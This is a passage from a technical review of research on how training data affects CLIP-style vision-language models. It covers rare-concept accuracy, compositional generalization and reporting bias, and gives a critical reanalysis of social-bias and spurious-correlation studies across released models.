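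The number of image-text pairs for a concept doesn't determine accuracy on its own either. The LAION-400M model did as well on concepts with 10 to 100 pairs as the CC12M model did on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000. The comparison is rough because the concepts in a column differ from row to row, but a model that has learned more in general seems to need fewer examples of any one concept.

The plots also make the relation look tighter than it is for individual concepts, because each point is the average accuracy for many concepts with similar counts. If a model recognises one concept 5% of the time and another 95%, their average of 50% may fall exactly on the line. Accuracy varied most among the most common concepts, and for the two smaller datasets it also dipped there. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", and to broad ones such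 as "dog".

### Near-copies, synthetic data and famous faces

A common concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, and this resemblance alone could produce the trend. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was considerably less accurate, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's count in the training data, so the resemblance explains some of the accuracy but not the trend.

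The second control used a model trained on 30 million pairs of synthetic images and captions, with a different mix of concepts from the web's. The same trend appeared. If concepts that are rare on the web were simply hard to recognise, changing their frequency should have weakened the trend. The more the synthetic frequencies differ from the web's, the stronger this evidence is against difficulty as an explanation. The image generator may also have poorly drawn concepts that were rare in its own training data.

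In a smaller test, Udandarao and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw 360 public figures by name, and six volunteers compared the results with reference photographs. The more often a name appeared in the training captions, the better the likeness. This result is harder to explain by differences in difficulty, because an obscure politician's face is presumably no harder to draw than a famous one's. But the test had few raters, and it measured image generation, not recognition.

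### Similar shortages in every crawl

Most concepts were very rare in every dataset, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. The correlation between concept counts ranged from 0.63 (Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC12M and YFCC, the dataset from Flickr). Adding another web crawl would therefore add more pictures of rare concepts, but even more of common ones.

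A concept that is rare in one dataset is usually rare across the web, so it may also have an unfamiliar name and poor captions. Researchers can't separate the effect of rarity on accuracy from the effects of names and captions by comparing one crawl with another.

The share of mismatched pairs varied much more, from about 5% in LAION-400M to about 36% in YFCC. It was 14% in LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive LAION images, and about 17% in Conceptual Captions and CC12M. To check these figures, Udandarao and colleagues judged whether the captions were relevant in 200 pairs from each of four datasets. They found 7% mismatched in LAION-400M and 40.5% in YFCC, close to the automatic results. YFCC's captions come from Flickr users, who often write about the occasion rather than what the picture shows.

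### Let It Wag!, a test of rare things

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts. Half of these concepts have fewer than about 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. Many are bird species, snake species or aircraft models, and others include eggnog and letter openers. The researchers collected 130,000 pictures from Flickr and two search engines and checked the labels by hand. They used only images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data.

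The paper describes drops of up to 20 points compared with ImageNet across 40 contrastive models. In its full results, however, the gap exceeds 20 points for 26 of the 40 models, and the largest is 36.8 points.

| Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, ViT-B/16 | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 37.9% | 30.5 |
| LAION-2B, smallest model | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
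| LAION-2B, largest model | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| WebLI, largest model | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| DataComp with a learned filter, ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Larger models narrowed the gap. Among them, accuracy on Let It Wag! was about 1.6 points higher for each extra point on ImageNet. This is partly because a model that already scores 80% on ImageNet has less room to improve there. But the largest model trained on LAION-2B still scored 22 points higher on the rare concepts than the smallest, even though the dataset covered the same concepts.

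In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best ViT-B/16 model scored 52.0% on Let It Wag! and 72.6% on ImageNet, still a gap of about 20 points. Training it took about 3% of the computing time of a standard CLIP run. A ViT-B/16 model trained with the learned filter had already scored higher on Let It Wag!, at 56.6%, in the tests by Udandarao and colleagues.

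The gap between the two tests probably reflects how similar the classes look as well as how rare they are. In Let It Wag!, a model must distinguish a wormsnake from a kingsnake and an Airbus A310 from an A300. ImageNet has many similar dog breeds, but it also has classes that are easy to distinguish. Even with plenty of pictures, a model would probably confuse two similar snakes more often than a banana and a bus. A fairer comparison would match each rare species with a common one that has equally close lookalikes.

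### Rare things and rare names

A concept can also seem rare because the test uses an uncommon name for it. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and searched LAION's captions for all of them. They then used a second language model, Llama 2, to remove captions in which the name meant something else, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" in a search for the animal. They adjusted the definitions they gave Llama 2 until, in a small sample, at least 85% of the captions it kept used the name in the intended sense. They couldn't tell how many relevant captions the search missed, and they didn't examine the images.

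The researchers also found that CLIP was more accurate on common concepts. MetaCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP showed a similar pattern when the researchers used LAION's counts, even though both models were trained on other data. This fits the strong correlations between datasets.

How often concepts appear in the training data gives some indication of a model's accuracy across a group of classes, but is a weak guide to its accuracy on any single class. On ImageNet, a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 55.2% on the rarest fifth of classes and 64.8% on the rest. Averages like these can hide much lower accuracy on individual classes. CLIP recognised more than ten classes, including the night snake, less than 10% of the time.

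Parashar and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the trained model unchanged. The first replaces each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the captions. For example, "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION. They kept only synonyms that CLIP's text encoder placed closer to the original name than to any other class name, because some of ChatGPT's suggestions were ambiguous. It 
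suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which could also match ImageNet's class for tabby cats.

The second remedy adds examples by searching LAION's captions to retrieve up to 500 pictures for each concept. It then trains a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings of those pictures and of the concept names, and combines the classifier's scores with those from the first remedy. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with "rare" meaning the least frequent fifth of the classes in each test.

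| Method | Common classes | Rare classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |
| Most common names | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 |
| Most common names and retrieved pictures | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 |

Renaming classes raised accuracy on the rare ones by 4.4 points, so part of the apparent shortage of pictures came from captions that used a different name from the test's. Most of the accuracy gap remained after renaming. The naming problem probably also affects Let It Wag!, which includes "bank swallow" and "thorn apple". Parashar and colleagues found that image generators drew both wrongly under those names but correctly as "sand martin" and "datura".

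The retrieved pictures helped common classes more than rare ones and widened the gap between them, perhaps because a search for a rare name finds fewer good pictures. The pictures came from the same collection that CLIP had trained on, so the gain suggests its image encoder had already learned distinctions that CLIP did not use when given only a class name.

### Whether more pictures would help

The log-linear relation compares different concepts in one dataset, not one concept before and after someone adds pictures. It therefore doesn't show that ten times as many wormsnake pictures would raise accuracy on wormsnakes by six or ten points. New pictures might add little if they were near-copies of the old ones, or they might be so good that a few hundred would be enough. If the captions said only "snake", the model would still not learn the name "wormsnake".

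LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M. If accuracy rises six points for each tenfold increase in concept frequency, a model trained on LAION-2B should score about four points higher on rare concepts. On Let It Wag!, the three model sizes that Udandarao and colleagues tested on both datasets gained 4.4, 5.1 and 8.9 points, about as much as predicted or more. But LAION-2B has more data on common concepts too, and the same models also improved on ImageNet by 2.5 to 6.3 points, so some of the gain on rare concepts may come from a better encoder overall.

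To test whether concept frequency affects accuracy, Liang and colleagues made rare concepts appear more often in small runs while keeping the amount of training the same. They did this by sampling more often from small groups of similar images. Accuracy on Let It Wag! rose from 13.4% to 20.2%, even though contrastive training already handles imbalance better than ordinary classification does. At least some of the correlation between frequency and accuracy is therefore causal.

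### Common things in unusual company

A model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of brooms and thousands of pictures of muffins but none of the two together. Balancing how often single words appear in the data does little to fix this. Parashar and colleagues point out that pictures collected for "keyboard" also tend to contain a mouse and a computer.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

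$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

Suppose a million captions include 1,000 with "broom" and 2,000 with "witch". Chance alone would put both words in about two captions. If 200 captions contain both, that is 100 times as many as expected, and the PMI is high. If "muffin" also appears in 2,000 captions but only one of them contains "broom", that is half as many as expected, and the PMI is negative. "Witch" and "muffin" are equally common here, so comparing their PMI with "broom" separates the effect of the pairing from the effect of a word's rarity.

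Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing, and tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. An image generator may draw unusual pairs less clearly, so they also pasted small pictures of other things into real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap on generated pictures only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

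These gaps combine two effects. An object that rarely appears with the target may distract the model, while one that often does may help the model guess the target, as a witch's hat would for a broom, without necessarily helping it recognise the broom itself. Both would be examples of spurious correlation.

The effect carries over to generative models. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model, on two sets of questions about pictures. On questions that needed more than a yes or no, accuracy was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely occurred together. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to say "yes" when the words in the question often appeared together. They suggest that such words would make a "yes" more likely whatever the picture showed.

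Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept only the examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP found the right photograph for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. It did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

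Success depended on how common each object was on its own. Wiedemer and colleagues summarized the counts with their geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. A pair with counts of 1,000,000 and 100 has a mean of 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rarer object raises the mean to about 32,000, while adding 900 pictures of the common one barely changes it. The rarest object therefore limits performance. The researchers recommend balancing objects when selecting data, but they did not train a model to test this.

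The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested CLIP differently. Wiedemer and colleagues gave it a caption naming several of the objects in a photograph and counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the top ten. If few other photographs contain a zebra or a bathtub, finding the one with both is easy. They also counted a combination as new if a photograph's five objects had never all appeared together, even when every pair among them was common. Qu and Xie asked CLIP to identify one object from ImageNet's classes, so the second object could only help or mislead it. CLIP can evidently handle new combinations, but an unusual second object still lowers its accuracy when the task is to name one object.

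### Facts that captions leave out

Counting how often objects appear in the data doesn't show which other facts the captions leave out. People who caption a photograph rarely write that the cat is to the left of the dog or that there are no parrots. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of fact that this reporting bias suppresses: position, number, negation, and what happens before or after the moment in the picture. They searched LAION-2B's captions for relevant words, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a match such as "right of way" has nothing to do with position.

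The table compares the resulting estimates with accuracy on multiple-choice tests (OpenAI's o1 gave numbers directly).

| Kind of fact | Share of LAION-2B captions | Guessing | Largest CLIP model tested | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 28% | 98% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 13% | 65% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 52% | 97% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11% | 59% | 88% |

CLIP did best on number, the most frequent of the four, although the pictures for that test originally came from LAION. It did worse than guessing on negation because it tends to ignore the word "not". For a photograph of a black dog, it therefore scores "a dog that is not black" higher than "a dog that is not white".

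Rarity is only part of the explanation. One caption in a thousand is still about two million captions in LAION-2B, far more than most concepts have. Kamath and colleagues argue that these facts are harder to learn because they look different from one picture to the next. A black shoe and a black horse share a colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" have nothing visible in common. They think this also explains why models cope with captions that don't call bananas yellow, as the models can learn the colour from other objects.

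Contrastive training may add to the problem. In a batch of unrelated image-caption pairs, a model can match a picture of a cat and a dog to its caption from the animals alone. Learning "left of" would help only if another caption in the batch described the same animals with their positions swapped. Kamath and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but examine only the data.

Collecting more of the same data helped little. Across 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs, accuracy on position and temporal order (before and after) did not improve with larger models or more data. Accuracy on negation improved very slightly, and only accuracy on number improved clearly. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, so speakers of those languages probably leave these facts out too. The high scores of o1 show that models can learn most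 of these concepts, but it is unclear how, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

Asking people for the missing facts changes what they write. Kamath and colleagues asked paid volunteers to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the original MSCOCO instructions, two captions in 100 contained a negation and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for both of these as well as number and position, the figures rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for number and position produced few negations or descriptions of before and after, so a curator would have to ask for each kind of fact explicitly.

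The benefit of training a model on such captions is less certain. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train one from scratch, so they trained LLaVA further on 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its accuracy on the number test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same amount of training but only 7% counting examples, it reached 50.7%. The test had only 507 pictures, so chance could account for much of the difference. The added examples were also counting questions with answers, which are closer to the test than captions would be.

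## Comparisons across many released models

Testing a large contrastive model takes far less computing power than training one. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, offers nearly 200 trained models for download. Researchers can measure the bias of each one and ask what best predicts it: the source of the training data, the amount of data, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) or the type of network. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models on a single graphics card. The weakness of this design is that nobody assigned datasets to models at random. If a company with a good filter also has a good training method, researchers comparing released models may attribute the effects of both to the filter.

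### Pleasant and unpleasant associations in 131 models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 embedding association tests on 131 models. Each test measures which of two groups a model associates more strongly with pleasant things, relative to unpleasant ones. The pairs were European and African Americans, women and men, young and old people, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. The tests used every combination of text and pictures, such as photographs of young and old people with words like "joyful" and "murderer". A score $d$ above zero matches an association that psychologists have found in people, such as a preference for flowers over insects or for European Americans over African Americans.

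They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. In slightly simplified form, the score of model $i$ on a test of kind $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{data}}+\beta_{\text{network}}+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\log(\text{dataset size})+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The term $u_j$ gives each kind of test its own starting level, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{data}}$ is the difference between models trained on a given dataset and models trained on CC12M, which Ghate and colleagues expected to be the least biased dataset.

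| Training data | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's private data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC (15 million pairs) | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

DFN stands for Data Filtering Network, a neural network trained to pick good image-text pairs, in this case from CommonPool. Its coefficient is much larger than any other. The type of network made no significant difference, and the number of parameters had almost no effect (coefficient 0.010). Ghate and colleagues also report no effect of dataset size, but this depends on their strict significance threshold. The coefficient was 0.062 with a p-value of 0.037, which would be significant at the usual 5% level.

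They conclude that filtering data for better performance tends to make social bias worse. The regression is weaker evidence for this than it looks, mainly because it also measures things other than social bias.

### Flowers and weapons in the average

The regression has 3,406 observations, one for each of 131 models on each of 26 tests. It pools eight tests that compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons with 18 tests about people. The average score was 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, compared with 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age.

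A model that places guns closer than guitars to "murderer" has learned what the words mean, and there is little reason to remove that association. More accurate models also scored higher on these tests. The correlation with accuracy on 35 image tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across the four combinations of text and pictures. Results were mixed on the tests about people, where the correlation was 0.35 for race when both the groups and the pleasant things were pictures, −0.51 and −0.27 in two of the gender comparisons, and not significant in most others.

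A dataset that produces more capable models can therefore get a higher coefficient without making them more prejudiced. Suppose one dataset raises the score by 1.5 on each of the eight tests about objects and by 0.2 on each of the 18 tests about people, while another raises every score by 0.6. The average increase is 0.6 for both, so the regression would give them about the same coefficient. The term $u_j$ doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for generally higher scores on object tests but still assumes that a dataset has the same effect on those tests as on tests about people.

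Averaging also hides biases that point in opposite directions. The age score averaged close to zero, but its standard deviation was 0.74, so many models clearly favoured the young and many others the old. A dataset whose models did both would look unbiased on average. The choice of pictures may also distort the scores. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies, and a model may place African Americans near these because it has learned whom the Klan attacked.

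The choice of CC12M as the baseline is another problem. CC12M replaces people's names with a "person" marker, and several of the tests use first names to represent groups. A model that has seen few names cannot associate much with them, but this kind of fairness may not extend to photographs. The baseline also seems to depend on very few models. In a copy of OpenCLIP's model list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the only two CC12M entries load the same trained weights. If that training run happened to produce unusually low scores, every coefficient in the table would be too high.

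The stated intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats a model's 26 scores as independent even though they all come from the same model. The coefficients also don't rise steadily with the amount of filtering. DataComp's is slightly lower than CommonPool's, even though Gadre and colleagues filtered CommonPool to produce DataComp. The results do support the narrower conclusion that associations differ more between models trained on different data than between models with different types of network. Ghate and colleagues have released their data, so someone could rerun the regression on the 18 tests about people, with accuracy as an additional factor.

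### Cars, cows and hair colour

Sarridis and colleagues measured spurious correlations instead of associations. They used ImageNet to measure general accuracy and CelebA to test hair colour classification with one misleading feature, the person's gender. They also used UrbanCars, which has two misleading features. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. If a pickup is on a city street beside a traffic light, both the background and the object suggest the wrong answer. The two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

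The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row refers to the number of patches, the small squares into which a model's image encoder divides each picture.

| Feature of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
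| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at general recognition but hardly better on the worst group in UrbanCars. Accuracy on that group correlated more strongly with the amount of training data. The near-zero correlation with parameter count depends partly on how the researchers worded the prompts. When they repeated the test with the 80 standard ImageNet prompts, the correlation rose to 0.19 for parameter count and 0.49 for training data.

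Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA too, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was only 0.27 for UrbanCars, where two models that scored 83.0% and 83.1% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4%.

To isolate the effect of model size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every pair within each set. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 pairs, by an average of 2.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy was lower than the smaller model's by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and equal in one.

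The UrbanCars decrease comes entirely from SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, which Google trained on WebLI. In the nine of 26 pairs that compare these models, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was an average of 14.9 points lower. In the other 17 pairs, it was an average of 1.5 points higher. Accuracy fell by between 10 and 48 points in all five steps from SigLIP's "base" size to its "large" size. Something seems to go wrong in the large SigLIP models on this test, but the figures don't show that larger models in general rely more on shortcuts.

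Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars also varies in ways that model size and training data don't easily explain. The larger MetaCLIP 2 model scored 5.9 points higher than the smaller one with small input images, but 45.6 points lower with larger images. Most of the published scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 images in each group and a margin of error of about six points. Chance in the selection of images therefore can't explain a drop that large.

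One possible cause is a general preference for one of the two answers. A model that ignores the background but answers "country" too readily might get 95% of the country cars right and 50% of the urban ones, whatever the background. Its worst-group accuracy would be 50%, the same as a model badly misled by cows. A small shift in the preference could change the score a lot even if the model's use of shortcuts stayed the same.

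A breakdown by group gives better evidence about shortcuts. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both background and object suited the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models thus seem to gain partly by making better use of context, which helps only when the context is typical, but they did not do worse than smaller ones on the most misleading pictures.

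The test covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* points out that researchers usually build such tests around the mistakes of models trained on ImageNet, which may differ from those of CLIP models trained on LAION. It presents CounterAnimal, a set of real animal photographs designed to expose shortcuts that CLIP models use.

### The claim that curation adds 25 points

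Sarridis and colleagues also report that curated data improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of a similar size. The figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on the DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% and models trained on "CommonCrawl-2.5B", which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%.

But CommonCrawl-2.5B appears to be MetaCLIP's data, which Xu and colleagues curated by balancing concepts, so the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets. Five models listed under that name elsewhere in the paper scored 70.8%, 69.2%, 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%, an average of 54.1%. In the OpenCLIP model list, the models trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs are tagged "metaclip_fullcc". Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes one of them as a MetaCLIP model, and rwightman's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_clip_224.metaclip_2pt5b*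 lists another's training data as MetaCLIP-2.5B.

The fuller list of averages doesn't show a clear advantage for curation either.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
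| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| "CommonCrawl-2.5B" (MetaCLIP) | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2.5 billion) | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 69.1% | 74.7% | 47.5% |

On UrbanCars, DataComp-1B is level with CommonPool-1B, and three MetaCLIP datasets rank lowest on this list. DFN-2B, which came from the same kind of filter as DFNDR-2B, is about level with LAION-2B. DFNDR-2B also includes the outputs of stronger models for the new model to learn from, which may explain much of its lead. It was created for the MobileCLIP2 family of models, which averaged 80.1%, so the effect of the data is hard to separate from that of the models.

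The tie between DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B also doesn't show that filtering has no effect. Sarridis and colleagues call the CommonPool data unfiltered, but in the OpenCLIP list, five of the six CommonPool models at that scale were trained on data filtered in some way. The DataComp-1B models were also 23 points better than the CommonPool models on ImageNet and 28 points better on CelebA's worst group, probably partly because many of them were larger or trained for longer.

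Comparing models with the same image encoder is fairer. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for two small encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide a picture into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 70.8% | 69.2% |

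MetaCLIP scores only 2.4 to 4.8 points higher than LAION in all four comparisons between datasets of similar size. Each difference is within the margin of error, and LAION is itself filtered. More data improved the large-patch encoder by about 14 points but barely improved the small-patch one, so the link between data size and worst-group accuracy may depend partly on the encoder.

The same table shows that the network's patch size does matter on this test. With the data held constant, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy in six of seven comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of network type on associations, but they compared broad network families, not patch sizes.

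### From 400 million pairs to two billion

LAION-400M and LAION-2B come from the same organisation, and OpenCLIP has models of the same design trained on each, so researchers can compare them to ask whether more data alone reduces social bias. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested 14 such models on photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt and with neutral expressions. The people had stated their own race and gender. For each photograph, the model had to choose one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

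The table shows how often three models chose "criminal". ViT-L/14 has nearly three times as many parameters as the other two.

| Model | Training data | Black men | White men | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 99% | 89% | 10 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 80% | 33% | 46 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 89% | 63% | 26 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 49% | 27% | 23 | 1.8 |
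| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 12% | 8% | 4 | 1.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 77% | 61% | 16 | 1.3 |

When trained on more data, the two smaller models classified fewer men as criminals, but the larger model classified far more. Its rate for Latino men rose from 2% to 71%. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), concentrated on ViT-L/14, the size at which more data looks most harmful, so a reader of that paper alone would not expect the opposite result in smaller models.

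Whether more data made the models more biased depends on model size and on whether bias is measured as a rate, a gap between groups or a ratio. With more data, ViT-B/32 labelled fewer Black men as criminals, but the rate fell much more for White men, so the gap between the two groups grew from 10 to 46 points. For ViT-L/14 the gap also grew, but the ratio fell slightly because both rates had risen so much.

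The jump in ViT-L/14 also overstates the overall change for Black men. The rate of "criminal" rose by about 65 points, but the rate of "suspicious person" fell by about as much, so the larger dataset mostly replaced one insult with another. The rate of "human being" rose by only about one point for Black men, while it fell by 56 points for White women and 41 for Latina women, and rose by 50 for Asian men.

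Birhane and colleagues warn that a different list of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse such results. They also note that LAION's builders lowered the CLIP-score threshold for the larger dataset, so it differs in content as well as size. The amount of training differed too. According to the file names in OpenCLIP's list, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 processed 32 billion pairs in training, counting repeats, while the LAION-400M version made 32 passes through its data, or about 12.8 billion pairs. Several of the 14 models are copies saved at slightly different points in one training run, and only three network designs have a model for each dataset. The study gives good evidence that more web data does not reliably remove racist labels, but weak evidence about the effect of dataset size itself.

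Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, repeated the comparison of LAION-400M and LAION-2B with about 11,000 portraits and nearly 5,000 pictures of people in everyday scenes. They tested crime-related labels and two sets of adjectives, one about warmth and the other about assertiveness. For two groups that receive a label at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, their measure of bias is

$$S=\frac{\max(p_A,p_B)}{\min(p_A,p_B)}-1.$$

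If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, $S$ is 0.5. The measure is unstable when labels are rare. Rates of 1% and 4% give a score of 3, while rates of 40% and 60% give only 0.5, although far more people are affected in the second case.

With more LAION data, the bias score rose in 14 of their 24 comparisons (two model sizes, two sets of pictures and six measures of bias) and fell in ten, although they write that "every measured bias metric" became worse. The most consistent increase was in racial differences in crime labels for ViT-L/14, from 2.8 to 4.0 on the portraits and from 2.2 to 4.6 on the everyday scenes. The share of portraits with a crime label stayed at 3%, whereas Birhane and colleagues found that the rates for this design rose steeply. The photographs and the list of labels seem to matter at least as much as the size of the dataset.

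Al Sahili and colleagues also compared LAION-400M with OpenAI's private dataset of the same size. They state in the abstract that LAION improves gender fairness, but in a later section they describe the models trained on it as more gender-biased. Their figures mostly support the later description. Averaged over the three types of label, gender bias was higher with LAION in three of four comparisons. In the larger model, the score for crime labels on the portraits was 2.18 with LAION and 0.23 with OpenAI's data. The source of the data may well explain this difference, but two datasets are too few to show which feature of the source matters.

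Increasing model size did not have a consistent effect either. Between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, both trained on OpenAI's data, the racial difference in crime labels rose from 1.8 to 5.3 on the portraits but fell from 3.6 to 1.5 on the everyday scenes. Al Sahili and colleagues call the effect on race flat, which describes the average of these two results better than it describes either one.

More data could strengthen some biases, because a model that fits web data more closely may also learn its subtler prejudices. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* covers 43 CLIP models and reports that only those trained on the largest dataset formed human-like impressions of traits that a face cannot show, such as trustworthiness. Since this finding concerns a single dataset, something other than its size could be responsible.

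### Why the same filter can look worse and better

DFN has the highest coefficient in the study of associations, while DFN-5B is near the top on both tests of spurious correlations. These findings are compatible because worst-group accuracy improves if a model can tell a pickup from a sedan, whereas the association score rises whenever a model separates two groups more consistently, including flowers and insects.

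A barely trained model whose embeddings are close to random has no consistent preferences, so its association scores will tend to be near zero and it will look unbiased. It will also fail on many of the cars. With better training, it learns that guns are dangerous and what a pickup looks like, which raises both its association score and its worst-group accuracy. Neither increase shows whether the model has come to link African Americans with crime.

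Some of the increase in association scores may still be social bias. A filter that selects pairs whose image and text clearly match could favour typical pictures, such as a male mechanic and a female nurse. These would help a model recognise both jobs but also teach it the stereotype. The correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and the picture-based race score fits this idea. The gender tests are harder to interpret, because a positive score means a model associates women more than men with pleasantness. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, which could mean a smaller bias towards women or a growing bias towards men.

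### Data and design that come together

Developers tend to pair a particular dataset with a particular design. Every SigLIP model in OpenCLIP's list was trained on WebLI. Sarridis and colleagues report identical averages on all three tests for the dataset MetaCLIP-5.4B and for a family of models called PE, which suggests that both sets of averages describe the same five models. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design on those models' scores.

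The 194 models also provide less evidence about data than their number implies, because they share only 24 datasets. A question about datasets therefore has at most 24 independent cases, and many of those overlap. LAION, CommonPool, DataComp, DFN and MetaCLIP all come from Common Crawl, and developers used OpenAI's CLIP to help filter several of them. Training more models on LAION-2B could make estimates of the effect of network size more precise, but it would not add a dataset to the comparison.

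## Training experiments that balance concepts

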